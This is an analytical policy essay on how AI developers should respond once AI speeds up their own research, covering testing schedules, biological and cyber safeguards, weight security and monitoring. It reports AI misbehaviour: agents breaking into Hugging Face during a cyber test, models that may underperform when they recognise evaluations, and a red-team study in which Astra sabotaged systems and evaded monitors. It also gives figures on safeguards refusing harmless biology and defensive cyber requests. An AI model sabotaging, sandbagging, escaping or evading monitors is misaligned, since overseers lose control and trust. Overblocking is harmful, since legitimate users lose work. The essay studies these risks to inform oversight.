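Anthropic disclosed its finding in the documents for its share offering. After filing Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, it changed the passage on its research threshold twice. Zinner compares the versions:

- **October 26:** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **November 2:** It added that it had already missed such an acceleration in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported.
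- **November 10:** It announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It stated that the finding did not rest on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

METR's two studies came out between the second and third versions, but Anthropic didn't present its finding as a response to them.

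Zinner makes a good case for relying on forecasts. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will make its safety decisions late. Anthropic warned investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators.

But anyone planning a biological safeguard needs to know when the acceleration will start and how large it will be. If the pace doubles today, the model in the example reaches the biological threshold in month 6. If it doubles six months from now, the model gets there in month 9, just as the safeguard is ready. If it triples then instead, the model gets there in month 8, a month before the safeguard is ready. Anthropic's filing doesn't give the size or date of the acceleration, or identify the models the company expects to cause it.

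### Why Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated November 9, the day before the final version of the passage. Anthropic wrote in the card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model didn't seem close to being able to replace the company's whole research staff, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

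The two documents are consistent because a rate of progress is measured across a series of models. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each one so far has brought three months' worth of ordinary progress. The company now expects each of the next two, released on the same schedule, to bring six months' worth. Testing its newest model wouldn't reveal anything unusual, because that model is an ordinary improvement on the last, even though the company expects its pace to double.

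The system card also does not account for Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders learned of Model 2 only through the August Risk Report, and a company may use stronger models for its research than any it sells. Anthropic wrote in the card that it planned to publish more about the overall trend soon.

### Which duties apply when no model has met the threshold

Anthropic's own plan for automated research applies most clearly, because the company tied it to the threshold, and a change in pace alone is enough to meet the threshold. Much of the plan was already under way, so Anthropic's main remaining duty is to report on the results. Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

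The policy leaves it unclear whether any model now counts as "highly capable", the status that can make external review mandatory. The most natural reading is that a model will get this status once Anthropic judges that the particular model has crossed the threshold. Until then, the company could run at double its old pace without triggering the external review rule, even though its finding rests on forecasts that outsiders can't check. Anthropic could fix this by applying the rule to every Risk Report it publishes after its pace meets the threshold.

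Outside reviewers have gained more access without that rule. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report, relied only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the November studies, METR had far more data and the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In September, Anthropic announced plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These arrangements are voluntary, and Anthropic made them before it announced that it had met the threshold.

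A forecast strong enough to meet the threshold suggests that Anthropic may be about to build a highly capable model, in which case its promises about competitors would become relevant. But Anthropic would have to delay only if it also had clear evidence of a lead. A week after Anthropic's finding, OpenAI published its High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in self-improvement. High is a lower bar than Anthropic's threshold, but the rating makes a clear lead hard to demonstrate.

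Anthropic also couldn't easily show that all its rivals were careful, so the finding probably didn't oblige it to delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing similarly, as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

### Critics and defenders

Some critics say Anthropic recognised the acceleration too late. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared METR's study with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz quotes this in a commentary published the day before Anthropic announced its finding. He adds that a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal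 data and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. He considered nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

Brinsa objects mainly to the secrecy, because if a model is helping to build its successor, oversight has to happen between the internal advance and its public disclosure, when outsiders don't know about it. Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if they were a condition of the investigation, and credits Anthropic for allowing it. He suggests that Congress obtain the full study, by subpoena if necessary.

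The doubling is disputed. There is reason to doubt it because the estimate is 1.4 when all developers are included and AI's share is uncertain. Lorica acknowledges these limits but still considers the central finding significant.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing to move fast. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company would lose to its rivals without it. News that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research may therefore attract investors as well as worry them. This interest is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated. In August, when it had private figures close to two, it chose the more modest public wording.

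### Biological and cyber precautions after the finding

Anthropic wrote on November 10 that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that more reports would follow. The passages that Zinner quotes from the filing describe no new biological or cyber tests and no stronger safeguards in either domain. As of November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had therefore declared the threshold met without publicly linking it to any change in its weapons or cyber precautions.

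Anthropic's biggest known step was to pause general releases later that month. In the earlier example, a pause from month 6 to month 9 would keep the model from the public until the safeguard was ready. But pausing releases doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from using its models to speed up research.

A pause on releases also doesn't show how dangerous the unreleased models are. Only tests can do that, and testing is becoming harder. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly in public models and getting harder to measure. Anthropic could have repeated its biological and cyber tests as soon as it met the threshold, but neither the finding nor the pause is evidence that it did.

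## Testing biological and cyber capabilities more often

More frequent testing is the mildest of the four responses. It doesn't restrict anyone's use of a model, and a company that finds nothing can return to its old schedule.

A company could shorten the interval between tests, for example from six months to three. It could test models while they are still internal, before customers can use them or thieves can steal them. It could also repeat the tests whenever its best model's measured performance has improved by a set amount.

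All of these give a company more test results, but not necessarily better ones. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the model gets two hours and one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, estimates that the people who took the same test had 2 to 10 times the resources. If the model would do much better with more time and tokens, repeating the test every week under the same limits wouldn't reveal it.

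### Why Anthropic gave up its three-month interval

In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for self-replicating models into a checkpoint, having decided that models at that level didn't need stricter safeguards. A model would reach the checkpoint by completing, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then start testing for full automation of AI research "and any additional risks", publish an update, and aim to have its next level of security ready or nearly ready.

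This is the closest precedent for a testing trigger, because a gain in autonomy prompted more tests without automatically requiring new safeguards. But Anthropic didn't list the additional risks, so the checkpoint didn't commit it to testing biological or cyber capabilities.

The same revision made some routine testing less frequent. Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model had improved 4-fold on a measure called effective compute, or when enough improvements from fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools had built up to potentially make an existing model more dangerous. Anthropic had no good way to measure those improvements, so it used elapsed time instead, and it lengthened the interval from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over improving their methods.

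If the pace of progress doubled, Anthropic would have to return to its earlier three-month testing interval to keep the amount of progress between tests the same. Its testers could then face the same problem they had with that interval before.

Even testing every three months wouldn't fully make up for the faster pace, because each round of tests takes time. Anthropic aimed to finish each round within about a month. Suppose a model crosses a threshold just after a round begins. With rounds every six months, the company finds out seven months later. At double pace, its models have by then made 14 months of ordinary progress. A three-month interval cuts the delay to four months, or eight months of ordinary progress, still more than the original seven. To get back to seven, the company would have to test every two and a half months, or keep the three-month interval and finish each round in two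 weeks.

### Retesting after every 4-fold gain

Effective compute measures a model's improvement by the extra computing power that would have produced it. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, effective compute has risen 4-fold, whether the company used more chips or better algorithms.

If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, a 4-fold gain takes this long:

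months = 12 × ln 4 ÷ ln *G*

Doubling the rate of progress turns *G* into *G*², which doubles the logarithm and halves the interval.

| Yearly growth at the ordinary pace | Months to a 4-fold gain | Months at double pace |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold, Anthropic's current illustration | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 12-fold, its estimate for 2018–2024 without improvements after training | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 35-fold, the same estimate with those improvements | 4.7 | 2.3 |

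A rule based on progress therefore tightens automatically when research speeds up, whereas someone has to notice the change and rewrite a calendar rule.

Before October 2024, Anthropic's testing method included a safety buffer: a model passed only if reaching a threshold would take at least a 6-fold gain in effective compute. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, it grows 3-fold in six months, which is well within the buffer. If it grows 81-fold a year, it grows 9-fold in six months, so a model could pass with the full buffer and its successor could cross the threshold before the next test. Retesting after every 4-fold gain avoids this. Even if the tests take a month, during which effective compute grows another 1.44 times, the total gain is 4 × 1.44 = 5.8, just inside the buffer. Anthropic dropped the buffer because it thought the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine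 how large it should be.

The 2024 policy called for a full assessment after either 4-fold growth or six months. At the ordinary pace of 9-fold growth a year, the six-month limit came first. Above 16-fold a year, about 1.26 times the ordinary pace on a logarithmic scale, the 4-fold limit would have come first. Anthropic therefore already had a rule that would have required more frequent testing after a modest acceleration.

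The drawback of such a rule is that it needs a reliable measure of progress, and Anthropic called tracking effective compute an open research question. METR's range for Anthropic's recent acceleration is 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. If the old pace was 9-fold a year, the next test would be due in 6.9 months at the low end of that range and 2.6 months at the high end. A maximum time between tests would protect against underestimating progress.

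The right interval also depends on how close a model is to the threshold. Under the old policy, if a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge could limit further training to less than a 4-fold gain until stronger safeguards were in place.

### Tests that follow the release schedule

Anthropic no longer sets a fixed interval between capability tests. It publishes results in periodic Risk Reports and in a system card with each model release, so in practice much of its published testing follows its release schedule.

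Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24. Mythos 5.1 followed at the start of September, Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These releases were five weeks apart on average, far less than the interval Anthropic had found too short in 2024.

A release schedule is a poor substitute for a testing trigger. Anthropic doesn't need to publish a system card for a model it doesn't release, so during a pause like the one in November, the releases that prompt most of its published tests may stop while its internal models keep improving. An improvement in biology alone doesn't require Anthropic to cover an internal model in its next Risk Report.

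The gap is wider for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of the core threats in its August report. Unless Anthropic releases a model, neither of its regular publications has to include new cyber results.

Testing before release can give a company several weeks' notice. OpenAI issued its August warning about Astra nearly four weeks before it published the model's system card, relying on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. A trigger would be most useful if it applied to the strongest internal model, whether or not the company planned to sell it.

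### Who runs the tests and how long they take

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, though outside organisations helped design or grade many of the biological ones. For each automated test, Anthropic sets a score above which it considers the result notable.

| Automated test | Outside partner | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus, in two long tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
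| Virology questions with images | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past the checks of companies that make it to order | SecureBio | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA and predicting how it will perform | Dyno Therapeutics | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above it on both parts |
| Predicting whether a virus shell will assemble | Dyno Therapeutics | The score of a standard protein model | Above it |

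The automated tests are fast. The model gets two hours for the RNA test, or 24 if it receives reports on earlier attempts, and up to 24 hours for the virus-shell test. Anthropic samples eight attempts under each set of conditions, and the attempts could run in parallel.

Tests that involve people are slower. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with specialists in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell which teams included plant-disease specialists. Anthropic also asked experts in biology and chemistry to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped. Recruiting participants, grading their work and writing up the results add to the 16 hours.

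Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The *Review* puts the price of a million tokens at $50 for the public version of the model, so eight attempts at the two-hour RNA test would cost at most $400. The virus-shell test has five sets of conditions, with eight attempts at each and two million tokens per attempt, so it would cost about $4,000. The *Review* also estimates that specialists in the field earn $150 to $250 an hour, so five biologists working 16 hours each would cost $12,000 to $20,000, not including pay for the AI specialists and graders.

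Finding enough experts for more frequent testing is harder than finding the money. Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. Two of those three thought Mythos 5.1 was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a score of zero. A single assessment by 20 experts might settle that disagreement, which monthly assessments by the same three would not.

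The *Review* agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably didn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, but warns that slow, subjective tests may become impractical as models improve faster. It also criticises Anthropic for not disclosing any independent check of its biological findings before the release. OpenAI, by contrast, had outside organisations test Astra's biology and cyberattack capabilities.

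Cyber tests are easier to repeat than biological ones because they mostly need computers. Long gaps between tests are also risky because cyber capabilities are growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow 2.4-fold between tests run every six months and 1.6-fold between tests run every three months.

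### The fast tests have run out of room

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that a higher score is impossible or no longer informative. On the virology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 in April, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Mythos Preview's system card. The next few models scored between 0.55 and 0.59. All of them scored more than twice as high as the average expert, so the notable score of 0.221 no longer distinguishes between them. Models have also passed the notable score on both long virology tasks.

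Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test for a different reason. Mythos 5.1 scored far below the notable level, but Anthropic doubts a high score would show that the designed DNA could work in a living cell. The RNA test can still measure some improvement, since only one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best human on prediction.

The slower tests are more informative. Anthropic ran two uplift trials on Mythos Preview, one on writing a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. In the first, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent.

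Scores in Anthropic's November exercise for Mythos 5.2 also had plenty of room to rise. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' 16 hours of work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. If the two exercises were comparable, that is a large change in a short time, and the virology questions would probably not have shown it.

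A company therefore learns least about biology from the tests it can easily repeat. The *Review* reports no known new automated test for novel biological weapons from Anthropic since May 28. Similarly, for AI research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's tests were saturated and that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Cyber tests saturate too. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz summed up the cyber results for Mythos Preview as roughly "yes". But people keep finding new software flaws, which gives cyber testers a steady supply of new material. OpenAI used such flaws to build a fresh test for Astra. Biology has no similar supply of new, safe problems with known answers.

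A good trigger would therefore set different schedules for different tests. When a company crossed the research threshold, it would rerun its automated tests on its strongest internal model within days, then repeat them after every 4-fold gain and at least every three months, updating the cyber tasks each time. Human trials in biology could stay on a slower schedule to give testers time to recruit more experts and write harder tasks, though the company could add one trial soon after the crossing. Separate schedules would keep frequent tests from crowding out better ones, as happened before 2024.

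### Whether more tests would reduce risk

Testing makes a model safer only if someone acts on the results. In the earlier example, an extra test wouldn't make the nine-month safeguard ready any sooner.

Companies sometimes take precautions before establishing that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI announced its precautions for Astra the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and restricted access to advanced biology help anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows that the company kept the same safeguards for that model in September.

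Those decisions depended on the company's willingness to act on an uncertain result. Acting is easier when the company has decided beforehand which result calls for which response. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear how high the biology results for Mythos 5.2 would have had to be to cross the next threshold, and he doubts that its method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

Frequent testing could make this problem worse. Anthropic found modest biological gains in Mythos 5.1 over its predecessors, and three weeks later it found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. The more often a company tests, the smaller each change looks, and small changes can add up to a large one without anyone responding. Comparing each new model with both the last release and a fixed model from a year earlier would make the total change easier to see.

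Testing can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test, and running such tests more often gives models more chances to escape. OpenAI has since promised isolated test environments and recommended security controls for outside testers. A company should have these in place before it runs cyber tests more often.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being evaluated, which METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) calls evaluation awareness. In August, Anthropic said one limitation of its misalignment assessment was that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If a model holds back on every test, testing it more often will not correct the result.

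Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. This makes refusals less likely to lower the score, but even that version of Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks.

Frequent tests help a little in catching a model that holds back on evaluations. Anthropic evaluates several versions of a model during training and looks at the trend, so testers would have a reason to investigate if a rising score suddenly fell. This wouldn't catch a model that held back consistently from the start.

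One weakness of testing a model before release is that there is no evidence yet from public use. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusions about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

### Letting AI speed up the tests

If AI makes research faster, it may make testing faster too. Anthropic has already automated part of its search for ways around its safeguards. In a month-long round of biological tests, a 16-hour exercise takes only two working days, and AI could shorten some of the preparation, grading and writing that fill the rest of the month.

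AI could also write new tests, but someone has to know whether the answers are right, which is difficult in biology. Anthropic acknowledges that its automatic grader for the DNA test may reject some valid designs and pass others that wouldn't produce a working virus. Finding out which designs work would take laboratory experiments, which AI can't speed up as easily as grading.

Anthropic warns that AI systems might manipulate the evidence, so people would also need to check a sample of the AI's grading by hand, which would use up some of the time saved. Grading is easier to check for cyberattack tests, because an ordinary program can often determine whether an exploit has taken control of its target.

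## Raising safeguards in every domain at once

Extra tests give a company better information about its models but leave its safeguards unchanged. A company that crosses its AI research threshold could also strengthen the safeguards themselves, and it could do so in three ways:

- Step up everywhere: switch on the next level of safeguards in biology, cyberattack and every other domain, whatever the tests show.
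- Strengthen the shared layer: improve weight security, control over internal access, and monitoring, which reduce risk in every domain.
- Prepare now, switch on later: build and test stricter safeguards for each domain, but leave them off until evidence from that domain calls for them.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra give an idea of how each approach would affect people.

| Person | Step up everywhere | Strengthen the shared layer | Prepare now, switch on later |
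|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist using the public model | The model refuses more questions about viruses and toxins | The model answers as before, though a monitor may interrupt a long task | Nothing changes until the company switches on the new filters |
| Security researcher using the public model | The model stops helping to show that a software flaw is exploitable, unless the researcher has vetted access | The model answers as before, though a monitor may interrupt a long task | The researcher can apply for vetted access before the limits begin |
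| Company employee | The strictest development rules from any domain apply to all work | Fewer people can reach the weights, and monitors check what AI agents do | Some staff leave other projects to build and test filters |

Biologists could lose the most if a company raises safeguards in every domain at once. OpenAI already blocks some help with legitimate laboratory work, such as troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses. It offers exemptions from these blocks only to organisations it has vetted, whereas security researchers can apply for its cyber exemptions as individuals.

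A company that promised to raise safeguards in every domain might also find that the stronger safeguards did not exist yet. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI was still working out its Critical safeguards for biology.

### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI set precedents for acting without proof when they took precautions over biology in 2025. In May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is its package of filters, access controls and security measures for the lower biological threshold. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards.

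Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of ASL-3 so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this.

OpenAI announced its stronger safeguards in June 2025, two months before it treated GPT-5 as High. The rating was still precautionary more than a year later, so a precaution adopted under doubt can last a long time if nobody resolves the doubt. In September 2026, Astra scored above the marks OpenAI had set on three of four biological tests, but two of those tests may be saturated, and the company says laboratory studies could still change its conclusion.

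Both companies already had worrying evidence from biology when they acted, but a company that raises safeguards in every domain after crossing a research threshold might have none. The 2025 cases support acting without proof, but they don't show that a company should tighten biology filters just because its research has sped up.

### How OpenAI slowed Astra

OpenAI's response to Astra went further because it changed how the company trained its models. That response began with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several specialists thought the models involved had already reached Critical for cyberattack, which should have halted their development. OpenAI didn't say whether it agreed. Tyler Johnson, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, interpreted the threshold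 the same way but conceded that its wording could be disputed.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused the use of its strongest models on research computers wherever they could run code or reach the internet; stopped some training for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra; paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
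| August 18 | Still had its largest planned training run on hold, along with many smaller Astra jobs |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical; still held back some small experimental runs |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with limits on its strongest cyber abilities |

The training that OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Models often run code and use tools while they practise, so a capable one could attack real systems. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any code a model writes. It also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems.

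OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but in August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

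OpenAI also applied its alignment methods at more stages of training and asked for stronger evidence that models were behaving well. Staff could use Astra models widely as coding agents only after a period of restricted use.

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Jobs that met the new rules continued, and it moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. By the time OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, it had restarted the large run under the new requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

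Astra reached the public 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. By the end of September, it powered "dots", a line of always-on agents. OpenAI had meanwhile released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High for cyberattack. Both kept the previous generation's safeguards, so the full Critical response didn't cover every new model.

### Whether the response crossed domains

OpenAI responded to evidence about cyberattack risk, and it described the main dangers as hackers misusing Astra and Astra attacking systems on its own. But most of its internal safeguards also protect against risks in other domains. Encrypting the weights makes them harder to steal, whether the thief wants help making a virus or attacking a power grid, and monitors that look for unauthorised actions can catch an agent sabotaging any kind of research.

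OpenAI also took the pace of its research into account before its own threshold required anything. It wrote in August that "rapid progress in our internal research" had added urgency to the work, and it later rated Astra below High for self-improvement.

Astra also refuses harmful biology prompts more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the improvement probably came from a new training method that OpenAI used across the model family. OpenAI tested its models with prompts that other AI systems had written to get past their refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the prompts about the most severe biological risks, while Astra refused 98.2% and GPT-6 Sol, which never received a Critical rating, refused 81.3%. These figures leave out the separate filters on the public product, and OpenAI chose prompts that had worked on earlier models.

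OpenAI's response is best described as a cyber response made mainly through the shared layer. It shows that a company can tighten security and monitoring within weeks without rewriting its rules for biologists.

### What broad safeguards cost

SecureBio, the non-profit that tested Astra on biology, also measured how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

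Suppose that one biology request in 10,000 is harmful and that real requests resemble SecureBio's. Astra would then block about 2,200 additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. This could be worthwhile if the model would give real help to someone planning an attack. If the model is well below the threshold, biologists have just as many harmless requests blocked, but the public gets much less protection.

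Better filters can reduce mistaken refusals. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.5 refused 8.3% of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% and Astra refused 2.2%. A company that has time to refine a filter before switching it on should block fewer people by mistake.

The effect on cyber defence is larger. Defenders often build a proof of concept, a working demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, to decide which flaws to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build one under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. For authorised mock attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

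Vetted access therefore recovers most of the lost defensive use, but only for those who have it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work.

Monitoring can inconvenience outsiders as well. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might stop legitimate tasks, including some not directly related to cybersecurity. Long-running agents are especially likely to be interrupted. ChatGPT users can sometimes review the problem and continue, but when a company uses Astra through its own software, the task may end without that option.

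Most of the burden of the shared layer falls on the developer. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks took an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time, or about 23 years on a single chip.

A 20% overhead slows research by less than 20%. If all of a company's research computing needed monitoring and the company had no spare chips, the computing left for research would fall to 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%, of its previous level. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on computing raised to the power of 0.45, research would run at about 92% of its previous pace. In the earlier example, the model would reach the biological threshold in month 6.5 instead of month 6. The real slowdown would be smaller,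 because not all research computing needs this kind of monitoring.

Security work also takes staff away from other security work. In May 2026, Anthropic delayed its experimental security projects by more than four months so that the same people could fix weaknesses across the company sooner. A company that had to strengthen safeguards in every domain at once would face many more choices like this.

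### The five RAND security levels

Google's framework and Anthropic's recommendations both use a security scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in a 2024 RAND report. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each level on the scale corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

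| Level | Attacker that the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state hackers in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same state hackers when the theft is a top priority for them |

To reach level 4, a developer has to protect the weights against a large, skilled and patient team. The isolated weights and staff limits described earlier serve this purpose, because such a team could also recruit or blackmail an employee.

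Outsiders mostly put the leading companies around level 3, though the companies don't publish their own ratings. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates them as broadly equivalent to level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. IAPS's *After Mythos* gives a lower assessment, and considers most of them vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states.

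Anthropic's progress shows how long the remaining steps may take. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of isolated research environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, but it had put less effort into the physical security to match. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, almost eight months after it announced it had met its research threshold. At double the usual pace, its models would improve as much in that time as they ordinarily would in nearly 16 months.

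Even level 4 might not be enough. A reply to *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, argues that a model that could substantially speed up research would be so valuable that states would make stealing it a priority. Level 5 covers that case. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for that level, stresses that developers can't add the slowest parts at short notice.

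### Should safeguards follow each domain's own risk?

In 2024, Anthropic based its policy on "proportional protection", under which safeguards increase with the potential risk. On this principle, a company has no reason to change its biology filters when its research speeds up. Faster research does not make the model already in use any better at biology, and the company can give a more dangerous successor a stricter filter before releasing it.

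A strong objection to raising safeguards in every domain at once is that filters protect against outside users misusing a particular model, so evidence about that model should determine how strict they are. The objection is weaker if the company can't build the next filter in time, but the remedy is to start building it.

Defenders of a broader response point out that stolen weights increase the risk in every domain at once. A thief can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests and pass it on. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues for level 3 security partly because criminals might steal a model and publish it. Although a company can tighten a filter overnight, it can't take back copied weights.

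Faster AI progress also helps thieves. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns that AI will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. The RAND levels depend on what attackers can do, so if crime syndicates gained much better tools, a developer at level 3 could fall below it without changing anything. A company whose research is accelerating therefore has to improve its security just to stay at the same level. This is a reason to act on security at the research threshold, regardless of any biology score.

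But securing the weights doesn't deal with every danger. When Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in 2025, it also judged that the main danger from automated research was AI systems sabotaging the company from within. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an April 2026 case that even perfect security for the weights wouldn't have prevented, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

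A thief might also want the company's ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that research insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass on a few of them in a brief conversation. If AI discovers a much better training method, a rival with enough chips could use it without stealing any weights.

The shared layer therefore has to include internal access and monitoring as well as weight security. More capable models may be better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI told Astra to sabotage copies of OpenAI's internal systems while hiding the sabotage. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at deceiving monitors that saw only its written reasoning. It almost never deceived a specialised monitor that could also see its actions, but it had some success in avoiding the highest-priority alerts from OpenAI's real monitoring system. Because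 OpenAI had instructed Astra to misbehave, these results show its ability to evade monitoring rather than its tendency to do so.

### Stronger security now, stricter filters when needed

Raising safeguards in every domain at once is the hardest option to justify. It would place a large burden on biologists and cyber defenders even when the models they use haven't become more dangerous, and the next level of safeguards may not exist yet. Strengthening the safeguards that all domains share is much easier to justify, because it benefits every domain, the developer bears most of the burden, and delay could lead to an irreversible theft.

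Security does little against jailbreaks of the public model, so a company that crosses the research threshold should also immediately start preparing the next biological and cyber safeguards. OpenAI has already built something similar. It trained Astra with stricter limits on biology and cyber requests, which it leaves off for most users but can switch on for higher-risk accounts or settings.

If work on the safeguard in the earlier example started at the threshold, the safeguard would still be three months late unless AI shortened the work. In Anthropic's test of automated jailbreak-hunting, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, while outside participants had taken weeks or months.

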